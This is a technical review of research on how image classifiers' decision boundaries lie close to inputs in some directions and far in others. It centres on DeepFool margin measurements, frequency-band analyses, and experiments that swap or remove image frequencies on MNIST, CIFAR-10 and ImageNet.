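# Discriminative features, network architecture and the directions in which decision boundaries form

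## Decision boundaries, margins and how to measure them in chosen directions

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, until the network labels a set of example pictures correctly. Researchers have known since about 2014 that someone who knows the weights can make the network return a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The same network usually keeps its label under random noise many times larger. The label therefore depends strongly on some changes to the input and weakly on others, and this difference can be measured geometrically.

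A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so it is a point x in a space of D = 150,528 dimensions. The network computes one score per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the predicted label F(x) is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two top scores are equal. Between classes k and l it satisfies f_k(x) − f_l(x) = 0, and a point that crosses it gets a different label.

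The margin of x is the Euclidean length of the smallest change δ that alters the label:

margin(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x).

Often the interesting quantity is how far the boundary lies in some directions only. Choose a few directions and let V be the subspace of all their combinations. The subspace margin is then

margin_V(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that δ lies in V and F(x + δ) ≠ F(x).

The margin within a subspace V can never be smaller than the ordinary margin, since every change in V is also a change in the full space. A network is invariant in V to the degree that this subspace margin is large, so that moving the input within V hardly ever changes the prediction. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used the subspace margin as their main tool, measuring it for many images along a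 sequence of mutually perpendicular subspaces. They treated the results as a local summary of the boundary's shape.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. Suppose two classes, a single score f(x) = w·x with one weight per input number, and a label that depends on the sign of the score. To reach the boundary, δ must satisfy w·δ = −w·x. If δ has to lie in V, only the part of w inside V contributes to the product w·δ. Call this part, the projection of w onto V, w_V. The shortest δ that does the job points along w_V, which gives

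δ = −(w·x / ‖w_V‖²) w_V, and margin_V(x) = |w·x| / ‖w_V‖.

The boundary is closer in directions where the classifier has larger weights. If the weight vector w has no component in the subspace V, the subspace margin is infinite.

The formula also shows how little can be learned from the closest boundary point about distances in other directions. Suppose two classifiers have weights w = (10, 1) and w = (10, 0.01). At the point x = (2, 0), both give a score of 20, and their margins are almost identical, 1.99 and 2.00. Along the second axis, the boundary is 20 units away for the first classifier and 2,000 for the second. For a linear classifier, one could still recover w from the exact direction of the shortest change. A neural network's boundary can bend, so its closest point gives only the slope at that point.

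Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, where the two classes differ along one direction and the other 99 contain only noise. The median margin was 2.49 along the informative direction, 38.3 in the 99-dimensional space perpendicular to it, and 192.98 in a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise directions. The margins in the noise directions are finite because, in a finite training set, the noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance, and the classifier gives it small weights.

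### Approximating the margin of a neural network

A neural network has no such closed formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats. For a picture x with original label c, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. At the current point, for every other class k, compute the score gap f_k − f_c and its gradient w_k, the list of rates at which the gap changes with each input number.
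2. Divide the size of each gap by ‖w_k‖. This is the linear margin towards class k. Pick the class for which it is smallest.
3. Move along that class's w_k by the linear margin. If the network were linear, the point would now lie exactly on the boundary.
4. If the label is still c, go back to the first step from the new point. Otherwise stop, add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02, to make sure that it ends on the far side.

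In the 2015 experiments, the loop usually ended in fewer than three rounds. Replacing each w_k with its projection onto V in steps 2 and 3 confines the method to the subspace V, since every move then lies in V and so does their sum. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give the projected step in closed form for linear classifiers. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a subspace version of DeepFool throughout. They let pixel values go outside the legal range because they wanted the distance to the boundary and didn't need a plausible image.

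DeepFool is a greedy algorithm, and its inventors noted that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that flips the label. Any change that flips the label is at least as long as the margin, so DeepFool can only overestimate the margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2020) justified using it because methods that need more computation generally find very similar changes, but later measurements do not support this. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, point out that the shortest change must end exactly on the boundary and be perpendicular to it, and that DeepFool's change often does neither. On a ResNet-18, a convolutional network of moderate size, the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's change and the perpendicular was 0.14 (1 is ideal). Their method alternates DeepFool with a correction that turns the change towards the perpendicular, which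 raised the cosine to 0.72.

The lengths changed too. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the median margin was 0.31 with DeepFool and 0.09 with the corrected method. For a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, it was 1.36 and 0.80. DeepFool thus overstated the first margin by a factor of more than three and the second by a factor of 1.7. It also understated the ratio between the two networks' margins, which was about 4.4 with DeepFool and nearly 9 with the corrected method. These figures are for the full input space and don't measure how the error varies between subspaces. The ordering of large differences in the 2020 measurements is more reliable than their exact size.

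Most attacks in the security literature do not measure the distance from a picture to the decision boundary. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common one, starts from a radius ε that the experimenter picks. It takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, and after each step pulls the point back to within ε of the original picture. A run shows only whether the attack succeeded within that radius, and the change it finds may have length ε even where the boundary is ten times closer. One can repeat the attack at many radii and plot the success rate. Other attacks look for the shortest change, but some need a great deal of computation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted 90,000 gradient computations per picture for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 14 for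 DeepFool and 25 for their own method.

### Why random directions hide the difference

Comparing near and far directions requires choosing which directions to measure, and random ones do not work. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random S-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space keeps, on average, a fraction S/D of its squared length. For a linear classifier, ‖w_V‖ is therefore about √(S/D) times ‖w‖, and by the formula above the subspace margin is about √(D/S) times the smallest margin. Fawzi and colleagues proved this with explicit error bounds that tighten as S grows. When S is one hundredth of D, the factor is only 10, and a change ten times the smallest may still be invisible in a photograph. For a single random direction in a 150,528-dimensional space, the factor is close to 400, which is why networks tolerate so much random noise.

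Their proof extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small, and smaller subspaces require flatter boundaries. They tested the prediction on four networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each. Down to S = D/100, the average ratio of measured to predicted margin stayed between 1.00 and 1.10. Both margins came from a procedure similar to DeepFool, so an error common to the two would not show up in the ratio. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the same law differently in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They ran PGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at many radii and let it change only a random subset of the input numbers. The success curves for subsets of different sizes nearly coincided once they multiplied the radius by √(S/D), so an attack on S input numbers needs a radius about √(D/S) times as large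 as an attack on all D to succeed equally often.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues print the ratio upside down, as √(S/D) instead of √(D/S). With S = 3 and D = 100, their version gives 0.17, which would put the boundary closer in a subspace than in the whole space. That is impossible. Their own logistic regression confirms that the ratio should be √(D/S). Its median margin in a random three-dimensional subspace was 12.08, or 4.9 times the margin along the informative direction, compared with a predicted √(100/3) = 5.8. The error does not affect their measurements.

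In the same example, the margin in the random subspace is 12.08, far below the 192.98 measured in noise directions alone, because a random subspace nearly always includes a small component of the informative direction, and that component largely determines the margin. If we divide the input space into subspaces of equal dimension along random orthogonal axes, we will therefore measure about the same margin in each, even if the network's margin varies greatly with direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found this when they tried random axes on networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

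They therefore used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns. On a row of N pixels, pattern number k has the value cos(πk(n + ½)/N) at pixel n, counting from zero. A two-dimensional pattern is the product of a vertical and a horizontal one. Pattern (0, 0) is a uniform grey, low-numbered patterns change gradually in brightness, and the highest-numbered form a fine checkerboard. The patterns are mutually perpendicular and scaled to unit length, so the transform preserves distances and margins are the same whether measured in pixels or DCT coefficients. For ImageNet, they slid a window of 16 by 16 patterns along the diagonal in steps of 16, which gives 14 subspaces ordered from low to high frequency.

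The choice of DCT axes rests partly on precedent and partly on the statistics of photographs, whose frequency components are nearly uncorrelated. The paper acknowledges that the choice is imperfect. If the directions a network relies on were spread evenly over all 14 blocks, each block would show a margin about √14, or 3.7, times the smallest margin over all directions, and the plot would be flat even though the network was highly selective. A clear difference between DCT blocks is therefore good evidence that the boundary is closer in some directions than in others, while a flat curve could mean either that the network relies on the whole spectrum or that the axes are wrong.

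### Where near directions might come from

One candidate explanation is the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) claims that the tiny changes in adversarial examples alter patterns that predict the label. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels y = ±1, a feature g is useful if the average of y·g(x) over the data is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary shifts every x, within an allowed distance, to make y·g(x) as small as possible. A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but fragile.

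To show that such features exist, they took a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and picked a new target class for each training picture. They then changed the picture slightly until the network returned the target class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the resulting pictures look mislabelled. A new network trained on them still scored 63.3% on ordinary test pictures when the targets were random, and 43.7% when all pictures of one class were given the same wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is the stronger evidence, because in that version the visible content points to the wrong class and can only lower the score. With random targets, a little of the visible content can leak into the new labels, as the researcher Gabriel Goh found.

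A simple model from the same work connects this to margins. Let the two classes be Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ with a common covariance Σ. The best classifier is then linear, with weight vector w = Σ⁻¹μ. If μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.001, then w = (1, 100). From the centre of a class, the boundary is 11 units away along the first axis and 0.11 along the second. The boundary is nearer along the second axis, even though the class centres are close together there, because the data vary so little in that direction that even a small offset identifies the class.

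This does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. A decision boundary can evidently lie close to an input in a direction where nothing in the data explains it.

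The training method is a second candidate. Adversarial training, the standard defence, replaces the ordinary goal of a low loss on the training pictures with a low loss on their worst nearby versions:

minimise over networks f the average of max loss(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, each step of adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on the current images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. A fixed radius ε is appropriate here. Although the images shift by at most ε, the margins change a great deal, and by different amounts in different directions.

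The third candidate is the architecture, the plan of layers and connections fixed before training. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which may make some directions easier to use than others whatever the data contain. Margins measured on one finished network cannot separate these explanations, because they reflect its data, architecture and training together. An experimenter has to change one of the three, hold the others fixed, and check whether the directions in which the boundary is near also change.

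## A network given one useful direction out of a hundred

Nobody knows in advance which directions in a set of photographs carry information about the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore began with artificial data in which they had placed the information themselves. Each sample is a list of 100 numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x = U(εy, n), with n ~ N(0, σ²I₉₉).

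The first entry, εy, depends only on the label. The other 99 entries, n, are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 1 and are unrelated to the label. U is a random rotation, the same for every sample, that makes the useful direction, u₁, a mixture of all 100 input numbers. This guards against a network that treats single input numbers specially. Because u₁ is chosen at random, neither the network's layout nor its starting weights could have favoured it, so if the boundary ends up close to the samples along u₁, the data must be the cause.

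The network was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. It had ten hidden layers of 500 units, or about 2.3 million weights for 10,000 training samples, so it could have fitted a far more complicated boundary than the task needs. Training ran for 500 passes through the data, with a step size that fell linearly from 0.1 and no penalty on large weights. The trained network labelled every test sample correctly.

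The researchers then used the subspace version of DeepFool to measure the margins of 1,000 samples in four sets of directions. The table gives the median margin, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets, alongside the figures for the logistic regression described earlier, which they trained on the same kind of data.

| Directions in which the input may move | Dimensions | Network | Logistic regression |
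|---|---|---|---|
| The useful direction u₁ | 1 | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 (2.39–2.60) |
| Everything perpendicular to u₁ | 99 | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 (36.7–39.92) |
| A random subspace perpendicular to u₁ | 3 | 102.0 (30.68–229.5) | 192.98 (184.95–201.16) |
| A random subspace of the whole space | 3 | 27.90 (17.21–80.61) | 12.08 (11.57–12.59) |

### Reading the four rows

The small margin along u₁ almost follows from the perfect accuracy. If we move a sample along u₁ by the full distance between the classes, it lands on a point that could just as well have come from the other class, so a classifier that makes no mistakes must change its label somewhere on the way. Accuracy does not determine the distance to the boundary in the other 99 directions, so the remaining rows are more informative.

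The value 2.50 does not fit the stated data. The paper gives ε = 5 and puts the class centres at +ε and −ε, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each. The paper nevertheless reports a median of ε/2 without comment. It probably misdescribes the data, and ε was the distance between the centres in the actual experiment, which puts them at ±2.5. The logistic regression results support this. A linear classifier's margin along u₁ varies between samples only because the noise weights add a little to the score. The table's first two medians imply that this variation has a standard deviation of 2.49/38.3 = 0.065. With centres at ±2.5 and σ = 1, 90% of the margins should then lie between about 2.38 and 2.60, and the reported range is 2.39 to 2.60.

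Within the space spanned by the 99 directions perpendicular to u₁, the network's boundary is 12.36 away, five times as far as along u₁. The noise part of a typical sample has length √99, or about 10, so the change that flips the label is somewhat longer than the sample's noise. For one sample in twenty, though, a change of 4.85 or less flips the label.

With only three of the 99 perpendicular directions available, the median rises from 12.36 to 102, about sixty times the typical length of the noise in three dimensions. Much of this rise comes from having fewer directions. For a linear classifier with equal weights in all 99, the ratio between the two rows would be √(99/3) = 5.7. The ratio is 5.0 for the logistic regression and 8.3 for the network, but it depends heavily on which three directions are randomly selected, so this difference means little.

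In the last row, the small component of u₁ in a random subspace brings the boundary closer again. For the logistic regression, this component matters more than all the noise directions together, with the boundary at a distance of 12.08 in the random subspace and 38.3 in the 99 noise directions. For the network the order is reversed, with distances of 27.90 in the random subspace and 12.36 in the noise directions. The network's weak sensitivities to noise together bring the boundary closer than a modest component of the useful direction does.

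### How invariant the network is

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network is "approximately invariant" in the directions perpendicular to u₁. For a logistic regression that solves the same task, the boundary is 15.4 times as far away in the perpendicular directions as along u₁. For the network, it is only 4.9 times as far, so by this measure the network is about a third as invariant. The real gap may be larger, because DeepFool is essentially exact for a linear classifier but can overestimate a network's margin. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether DeepFool's error might itself depend on how informative a direction is, and the published tables are not enough to tell. But a search along a single line leaves less room for error than a search through 99 dimensions, so the factor of 4.9 is more likely too high than too low.

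The authors noted that the network's margins vary a lot between samples and that this might point to a complicated boundary. They added that a linear classifier would also show similar fluctuations and finite margins. They are right about the finite margins, but a linear classifier's margins in two subspaces have the same ratio for every sample, because the sample x appears only in the numerator of the margin formula. In the logistic regression, for example, the perpendicular margin is 15.4 times the margin along u₁ at the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile.

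The network's perpendicular margins differ by a factor of 6.5 between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and its margins along u₁ differ by a factor of 1.9. Both vary more than a flat boundary would allow. A flat boundary with a median margin of 12.36 in the noise directions would give margins between about 2.2 and 2.8 along u₁, but the network's margins range from 1.74 to 3.22. Either the boundary bends from place to place or DeepFool's error changes from sample to sample, and probably both.

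A network's starting weights may partly explain why it keeps more sensitivity to noise than a linear model does. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) treats a more extreme case, in which all the training data lie in a subspace and the directions outside it contain neither signal nor noise. Each training step changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The paper proves that the trained network has a large gradient perpendicular to the data, and that this gradient grows as the data occupy fewer dimensions. A large gradient makes a nearby decision boundary likely but doesn't guarantee one.

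This theorem does not apply directly to the single-feature data, because noise fills all 99 other directions and training does change the weights there. But once the network labels its samples confidently, the gradient of the loss is small, so training does little to remove what remains of the random initial weights. This explanation is plausible, but the 2020 experiment did not test it.

### Why a finite training set leaves finite margins

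The logistic regression's finite margins in the noise directions come from small weights that it acquires by chance. The supplement by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues calculates the size of such weights for a linear classifier simple enough to solve by hand. It starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase y·(w·x) on every training sample. The gradient for one sample is yx, so the weights after the step are

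w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

In unrotated coordinates, the weight on the useful direction is w₁ = Σ yᵢ(εyᵢ) = Nε, because yᵢ² = 1 and each sample therefore adds ε. The weights on the noise directions are w₂ = Σ yᵢnᵢ. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so multiplying it by ±1 does not change its distribution, and w₂ is a sum of N independent noise vectors. Each entry of w₂ has mean zero and standard deviation σ√N. The useful weight grows in proportion to N, and the noise weights only in proportion to √N. More data make the noise weights relatively smaller, but no finite N brings them to zero.

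The margins follow from the linear formula. Let ξ be the margin along u₁ divided by the margin in a subspace of S noise directions. The score w·x cancels, which leaves the length of the noise weights in that subspace divided by w₁:

ξ² = ‖w₂ within the subspace‖² / (N²ε²) ~ (σ²/(Nε²)) χ²_S.

Here χ²_S is the chi-squared distribution, the sum of S squared standard normal variables, whose typical value is close to S.

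The proposition that opens the supplement gives a different result, ξ² ~ Nσ²χ²_S, which is the distribution of the numerator alone. With the experiment's numbers, this formula would put the boundary about a thousand times closer in the noise directions than in the useful one, and more data would make the imbalance worse. The proof derives the correct formula, and the median and variance given in the proposition agree with the proof. The error is in both the preprint and the published supplement.

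With N = 10,000 samples, σ = 1 and class centres at ±2.5, the useful weight is 25,000 and each noise weight is typically about 100. The vector of all 99 noise weights has a length of about 995. The boundary is 2.5 away along u₁, about 63 away in the 99 noise directions, and about 400 away in three of them. For the logistic regression, the measured distances were 38.3 in the 99 noise directions and 193 in three of them, so hundreds of passes through the data left it with relatively larger noise weights than a single step would have. The margin in useless directions grows with √N, so doubling it takes four times as many samples.

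### When the nearest boundary lies in a useless direction

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took the one-step classifier from *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019). Nagarajan and Kolter wanted to show that a classifier can be accurate on new data even though a standard type of mathematical guarantee fails for it. In their version, the noise has many more dimensions than there are training samples. With m samples and D noise directions, the class centres are 2/√m from the origin and each noise entry has variance 32/D. The formula above then gives ξ² ≈ 32/4 = 8, so the boundary is about 2.8 times closer in the noise directions than along the useful direction.

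The classifier still labels nearly all new samples correctly, because their noise rarely aligns with the noise weights. The noise in a training sample does align with them and adds about 32 to the sample's score, while the useful part adds 4. Reversing the sign of the noise therefore flips the predicted label. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this reversal flips the predictions for the entire training set at once.

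Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose using small margins to identify the directions a network relies on. This works in their synthetic data because there are about 100 samples per dimension. With few samples per dimension, an accurate classifier can have its nearest boundary in directions that carry no information about the label, because it has memorised noise. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images with 150,528 pixel values each, or fewer than nine images per dimension. The comparison is rough, since the pixels of a photograph do not vary independently and the derivation does not cover deep networks. Still, a small margin in a direction is weaker evidence of useful information in ImageNet than the synthetic experiment suggests.

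Training time matters as well. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression without a penalty on its weights approaches the direction that maximises the smallest margin in the training set as training continues. For the single-feature data, this direction is u₁. All samples are equally far from the midpoint along u₁, so tilting the boundary into the noise directions could increase the smallest margin only if it moved every sample further away. All 10,000 noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, would then have to lie on the same side of some plane through the origin. For random points in 99 dimensions, the chance of this is negligible.

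After unlimited training, the noise weights would therefore vanish relative to the useful one, and the margins in the noise directions would become infinite even though the training set is finite. Soudry and colleagues also showed that convergence to this limit is extremely slow, so no practical training run comes close. The claim that these margins are never infinite is strictly true of the one-step classifier. For ordinary logistic regression, the finite margins depend on both limited data and limited training.

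### How far the example carries

The experiment shows that a large network with more than enough capacity can form its boundary mainly where the data carry information, in a direction it could have learned only from the data. The task is very favourable, since one feature separates the classes completely, a flat boundary is enough, and the class centres are five noise standard deviations apart. Photographs probably contain many features, some of them weak, and the useful ones may not lie along straight lines. The reviewer who asked about DeepFool also wrote that the synthetic data looked too simple to support a causal claim about real images. The authors' reply eased most of this concern, though the reviewer still saw possible confounding factors. With a single feature, the experiment also cannot show which of two competing features a network would use, a question the same paper examines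 with a second synthetic dataset.

The choice of network limits the result too. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every input number in its first layer, and if its starting weights are symmetric under rotation, it learns a task equally well however the data are rotated. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown that one direction is easier to learn than another. Convolutional networks, which most work on images uses, lack this symmetry, and a later experiment tested them on the same kind of task in many orientations.

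## Image classifiers whose useful frequencies are swapped, removed or restored

The useful directions in photographs are not known in advance, so a network's margins cannot be checked against them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead measured the margins of ordinary image classifiers in different frequency bands. They then changed which frequencies carried information about the label, trained new networks and checked whether the margins changed too. These networks were convolutional, so their architecture could itself have favored some directions, unlike that of the fully connected network in the synthetic experiment.

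### Margins from low to high frequency

The DCT coefficients of an N by N pixel image form an N by N table for each colour, from uniform grey at the top left to the finest checkerboard at the bottom right. The sliding window described earlier covers K by K patterns and moves down the table's diagonal in steps of T. Plotting the median subspace margin at each position gives a curve from low to high frequency.

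On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, K was 8 and T was 1, which gives 21 blocks. Neighbouring blocks share 49 of their 64 patterns, and this overlap accounts for part of the curve's smoothness. On CIFAR-10, K was 8 and T was 2, which gives 13 blocks. The 14 blocks on ImageNet do not overlap. The researchers used 1,000 test images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 500 for ImageNet. The paper's formula includes only the K patterns on each block's diagonal, but its text and diagram describe the whole block.

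On ImageNet, the 14 diagonal blocks hold only one fourteenth of all the patterns, and none that are coarse in one direction and very fine in the other. The researchers therefore also measured margins on a grid of blocks spread over the whole table, and found the same trend from low to high frequency.

On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were nearly even across the spectrum. Within each dataset, the trend was similar for every architecture tried. The ImageNet architectures were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which are convolutional networks that differ in depth and wiring. Training and test images had almost the same margins.

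The control with random axes gave flat curves, so the rise on MNIST is not a by-product of the window or of DeepFool. The control is less informative for CIFAR-10, where the DCT curve is also nearly flat. The authors believe this is because the CIFAR-10 network uses the whole spectrum, but the DCT axes could instead be badly aligned with the features it uses.

A later study that did not fix its axes in advance is at least consistent with their reading. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures and searched for the nearest boundary point to each, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, continuing for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, so a CIFAR-10 network has many directions in which the boundary is close. For an ordinary network, the changes only became visible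 to a person beyond the fiftieth direction. But Paiton and colleagues did not sort these directions by frequency, and 50 directions out of 3,072 cannot show where a network is invariant.

### Swapping low and high frequencies

If the architecture alone made the low-frequency margins small, they would stay small on any data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by computing the DCT of every picture, reversing the N × N table of coefficients left to right and top to bottom, and transforming it back. This moves the coefficient at (i, j) to (N − 1 − i, N − 1 − j), so a picture's average brightness becomes the strength of its finest checkerboard pattern, and its broad shapes become fine texture.

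The swap only exchanges perpendicular axes, so it preserves every distance. Any classifier of ordinary pictures can be turned into an equally accurate classifier of swapped pictures by undoing the swap first. The new classifier's margin curve is an exact mirror image of the original's. A training procedure with no preference among frequencies would do equally well on both versions. Any consistent loss of accuracy on swapped pictures, or departure from the mirror image, therefore comes from the architecture or the training settings.

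The researchers trained new networks on the swapped images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, although the new curves did not exactly mirror the old ones. On CIFAR-10, the swap had little visible effect because the original curve was nearly flat. The table gives each network's test accuracy on the kind of image it was trained on.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary pictures | Swapped pictures |
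|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 87.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

The eight-point drop on ImageNet has at least two possible causes. To save computation, the researchers stopped training on swapped pictures at epoch 68 of a planned 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The ordinary ResNet-50 came pretrained from the PyTorch software library, and the paper lists its training settings as unknown, so they may have differed. The CIFAR-10 comparison is better controlled, since both versions trained for 50 epochs with the same settings. All three networks still lost between 1.4 and 2.0 points on swapped pictures. The settings came from entries to DAWNBench, a benchmark for fast training,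 and the researchers did not retune them for swapped pictures. So something in the architectures or the settings probably favours pictures with their information at the usual frequencies.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues go further, writing that the margins "are necessarily caused by the information present in the data" and that their experiments rule out the architecture as an alternative explanation. The swap shows that the data determine which end of the spectrum has the small margins on MNIST and ImageNet, but the architecture could still contribute. An architecture that merely made some margins larger and others smaller would produce the same reversal with the same imperfect mirroring. The swap also tests only one set of axes, and a later study repeated the reversal in the directions that a given architecture favours.

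### Removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10

In the second intervention, the researchers kept only the 16 by 16 square of lowest-frequency coefficients in each CIFAR-10 picture, a quarter of the total, and set the rest to zero. The table compares networks trained on these low-pass pictures with networks trained on ordinary ones.

| Network | Trained on ordinary, tested on ordinary | Trained on ordinary, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on ordinary | Trained on low-pass, tested on low-pass |
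|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.4% | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |

For the DenseNet-121 trained on low-pass filtered images, the margin curve rose steeply at high frequencies, where the ordinary network's curve was flat. The ordinary network's curve was therefore flat because its boundary was close to its inputs at high frequencies, not because the axes were badly chosen. Training without those frequencies moved the boundary away.

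The 27.45% in the table supports this without relying on DeepFool. Filtering a picture moves it only within the deleted frequencies, by the length of its high-frequency part. If this changes the predicted label, the margin in those frequencies is at most that length. Filtering the test pictures lowers the ordinary DenseNet-121's accuracy by 65.6 points, so it changes the predicted label of at least 65.6% of them.

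The paper's main text gives this figure only for DenseNet-121. By the same reasoning, filtering changes the label of at least 43% of the images for ResNet-18 and at least 28% for VGG-19. All three networks were trained on the same images, so dependence on high frequencies varies a good deal with architecture, even where the margin curves have similar shapes.

Training on low-pass pictures reduced accuracy on ordinary ones only slightly, by about 3.4 points for DenseNet-121. The resulting networks are highly but not completely invariant to high-frequency changes, so the authors go too far in inferring that no such change can flip the output. In the highest-frequency block, the 5th percentile of the margin was 5.05, which is finite, though large compared with the changes of length 1 that the team later used for adversarial training on this dataset. All three low-pass networks also scored slightly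 higher on ordinary pictures than on the filtered pictures they were trained on. For DenseNet-121 the gap is 1.16 points, so restoring the high frequencies must change the prediction for at least 1.16% of pictures.

The researchers also continued training the ordinary DenseNet-121 for a few epochs (passes through the data) on low-pass pictures only, with a small learning rate so that each step moved the weights only slightly. Its high-frequency margins grew as well, and it scored 90.79% on ordinary pictures. A few epochs were evidently enough to remove a boundary that had already formed.

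### Removing the low frequencies from MNIST

For the digits, the team deleted the 14 by 14 square of lowest frequencies. A ResNet-18 trained on what remained reached 98.71% accuracy on test digits filtered in the same way, while the ordinary ResNet-18 scored only 15.73% on them. The network trained on filtered digits had larger margins at low frequencies and relied on the high frequencies that the ordinary network had not used.

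This result limits what a margin curve can show about a dataset. The high frequencies of MNIST contain enough information to label almost every digit, but the ordinary network uses the low frequencies, and its boundary is far away in the high-frequency directions. A small margin in a band suggests that the band carries information the network uses, but a large margin does not show that the band is uninformative. A footnote in the paper acknowledges this and adds that deleting the high frequencies of MNIST does not reduce accuracy.

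A possible reason is that gradient descent learns some features more slowly than others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) consider data with one feature that varies widely and almost separates the classes, and another that varies little and separates them completely. For example, wing length distinguishes most birds from insects, though some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, while the presence of a beak distinguishes them all. The widely varying feature forces the training steps to be small, which slows learning of the other feature. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, they prove that the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance feature grows with the square of the ratio between the two features' standard deviations. If one feature varies ten times as much as the other, learning the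 second takes about a hundred times as long.

Most of the variation in both digits and photographs is at low frequencies. If these are enough to label the training digits, the loss will be close to zero before the network has put much weight on high frequencies. A large margin at high frequencies may therefore depend on training time as well as on the data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained their MNIST networks for 30 epochs.

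Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks for up to 1,000 epochs on MNIST and 4,000 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving early, but the share of images that withstood PGD, the fixed-radius attack, kept rising. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 60% when the attack could change each input number by up to 8/255. That is suspicious because it exceeds the 47% they cite for adversarial training. When the loss is almost zero, its gradient can be too small for PGD to follow, so the attack can fail even if the boundary has not moved. Haldar and colleagues did not measure the distance to the boundary directly. The gain also disappeared when they added batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values and is used in both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

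### Forgetting the high frequencies and learning them again

The last experiment in the series changed one network's training data partway through. It used two filtered versions of CIFAR-10, the low-pass version described above and a high-pass version that kept only the 16 by 16 square of highest frequencies. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on both versions together, then on the low-pass images alone for 30 epochs, and then on both again for another 30.

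| Stage | Accuracy on low-pass pictures | Accuracy on high-pass pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both versions | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| After 30 epochs on low-pass only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| After 30 more epochs on both | 86.1% | 59.11% |

The 57.29% accuracy in the first row is the most direct evidence that the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 carry information about the label, since guessing among ten classes gives 10%. After the second stage, the network's accuracy on high-pass pictures was at chance. The researchers also measured the margins of 1,000 low-pass test pictures at each stage. In the high-frequency directions, the boundary was close to these pictures after the first stage, far from them after the second, and back in nearly its original position after the third.

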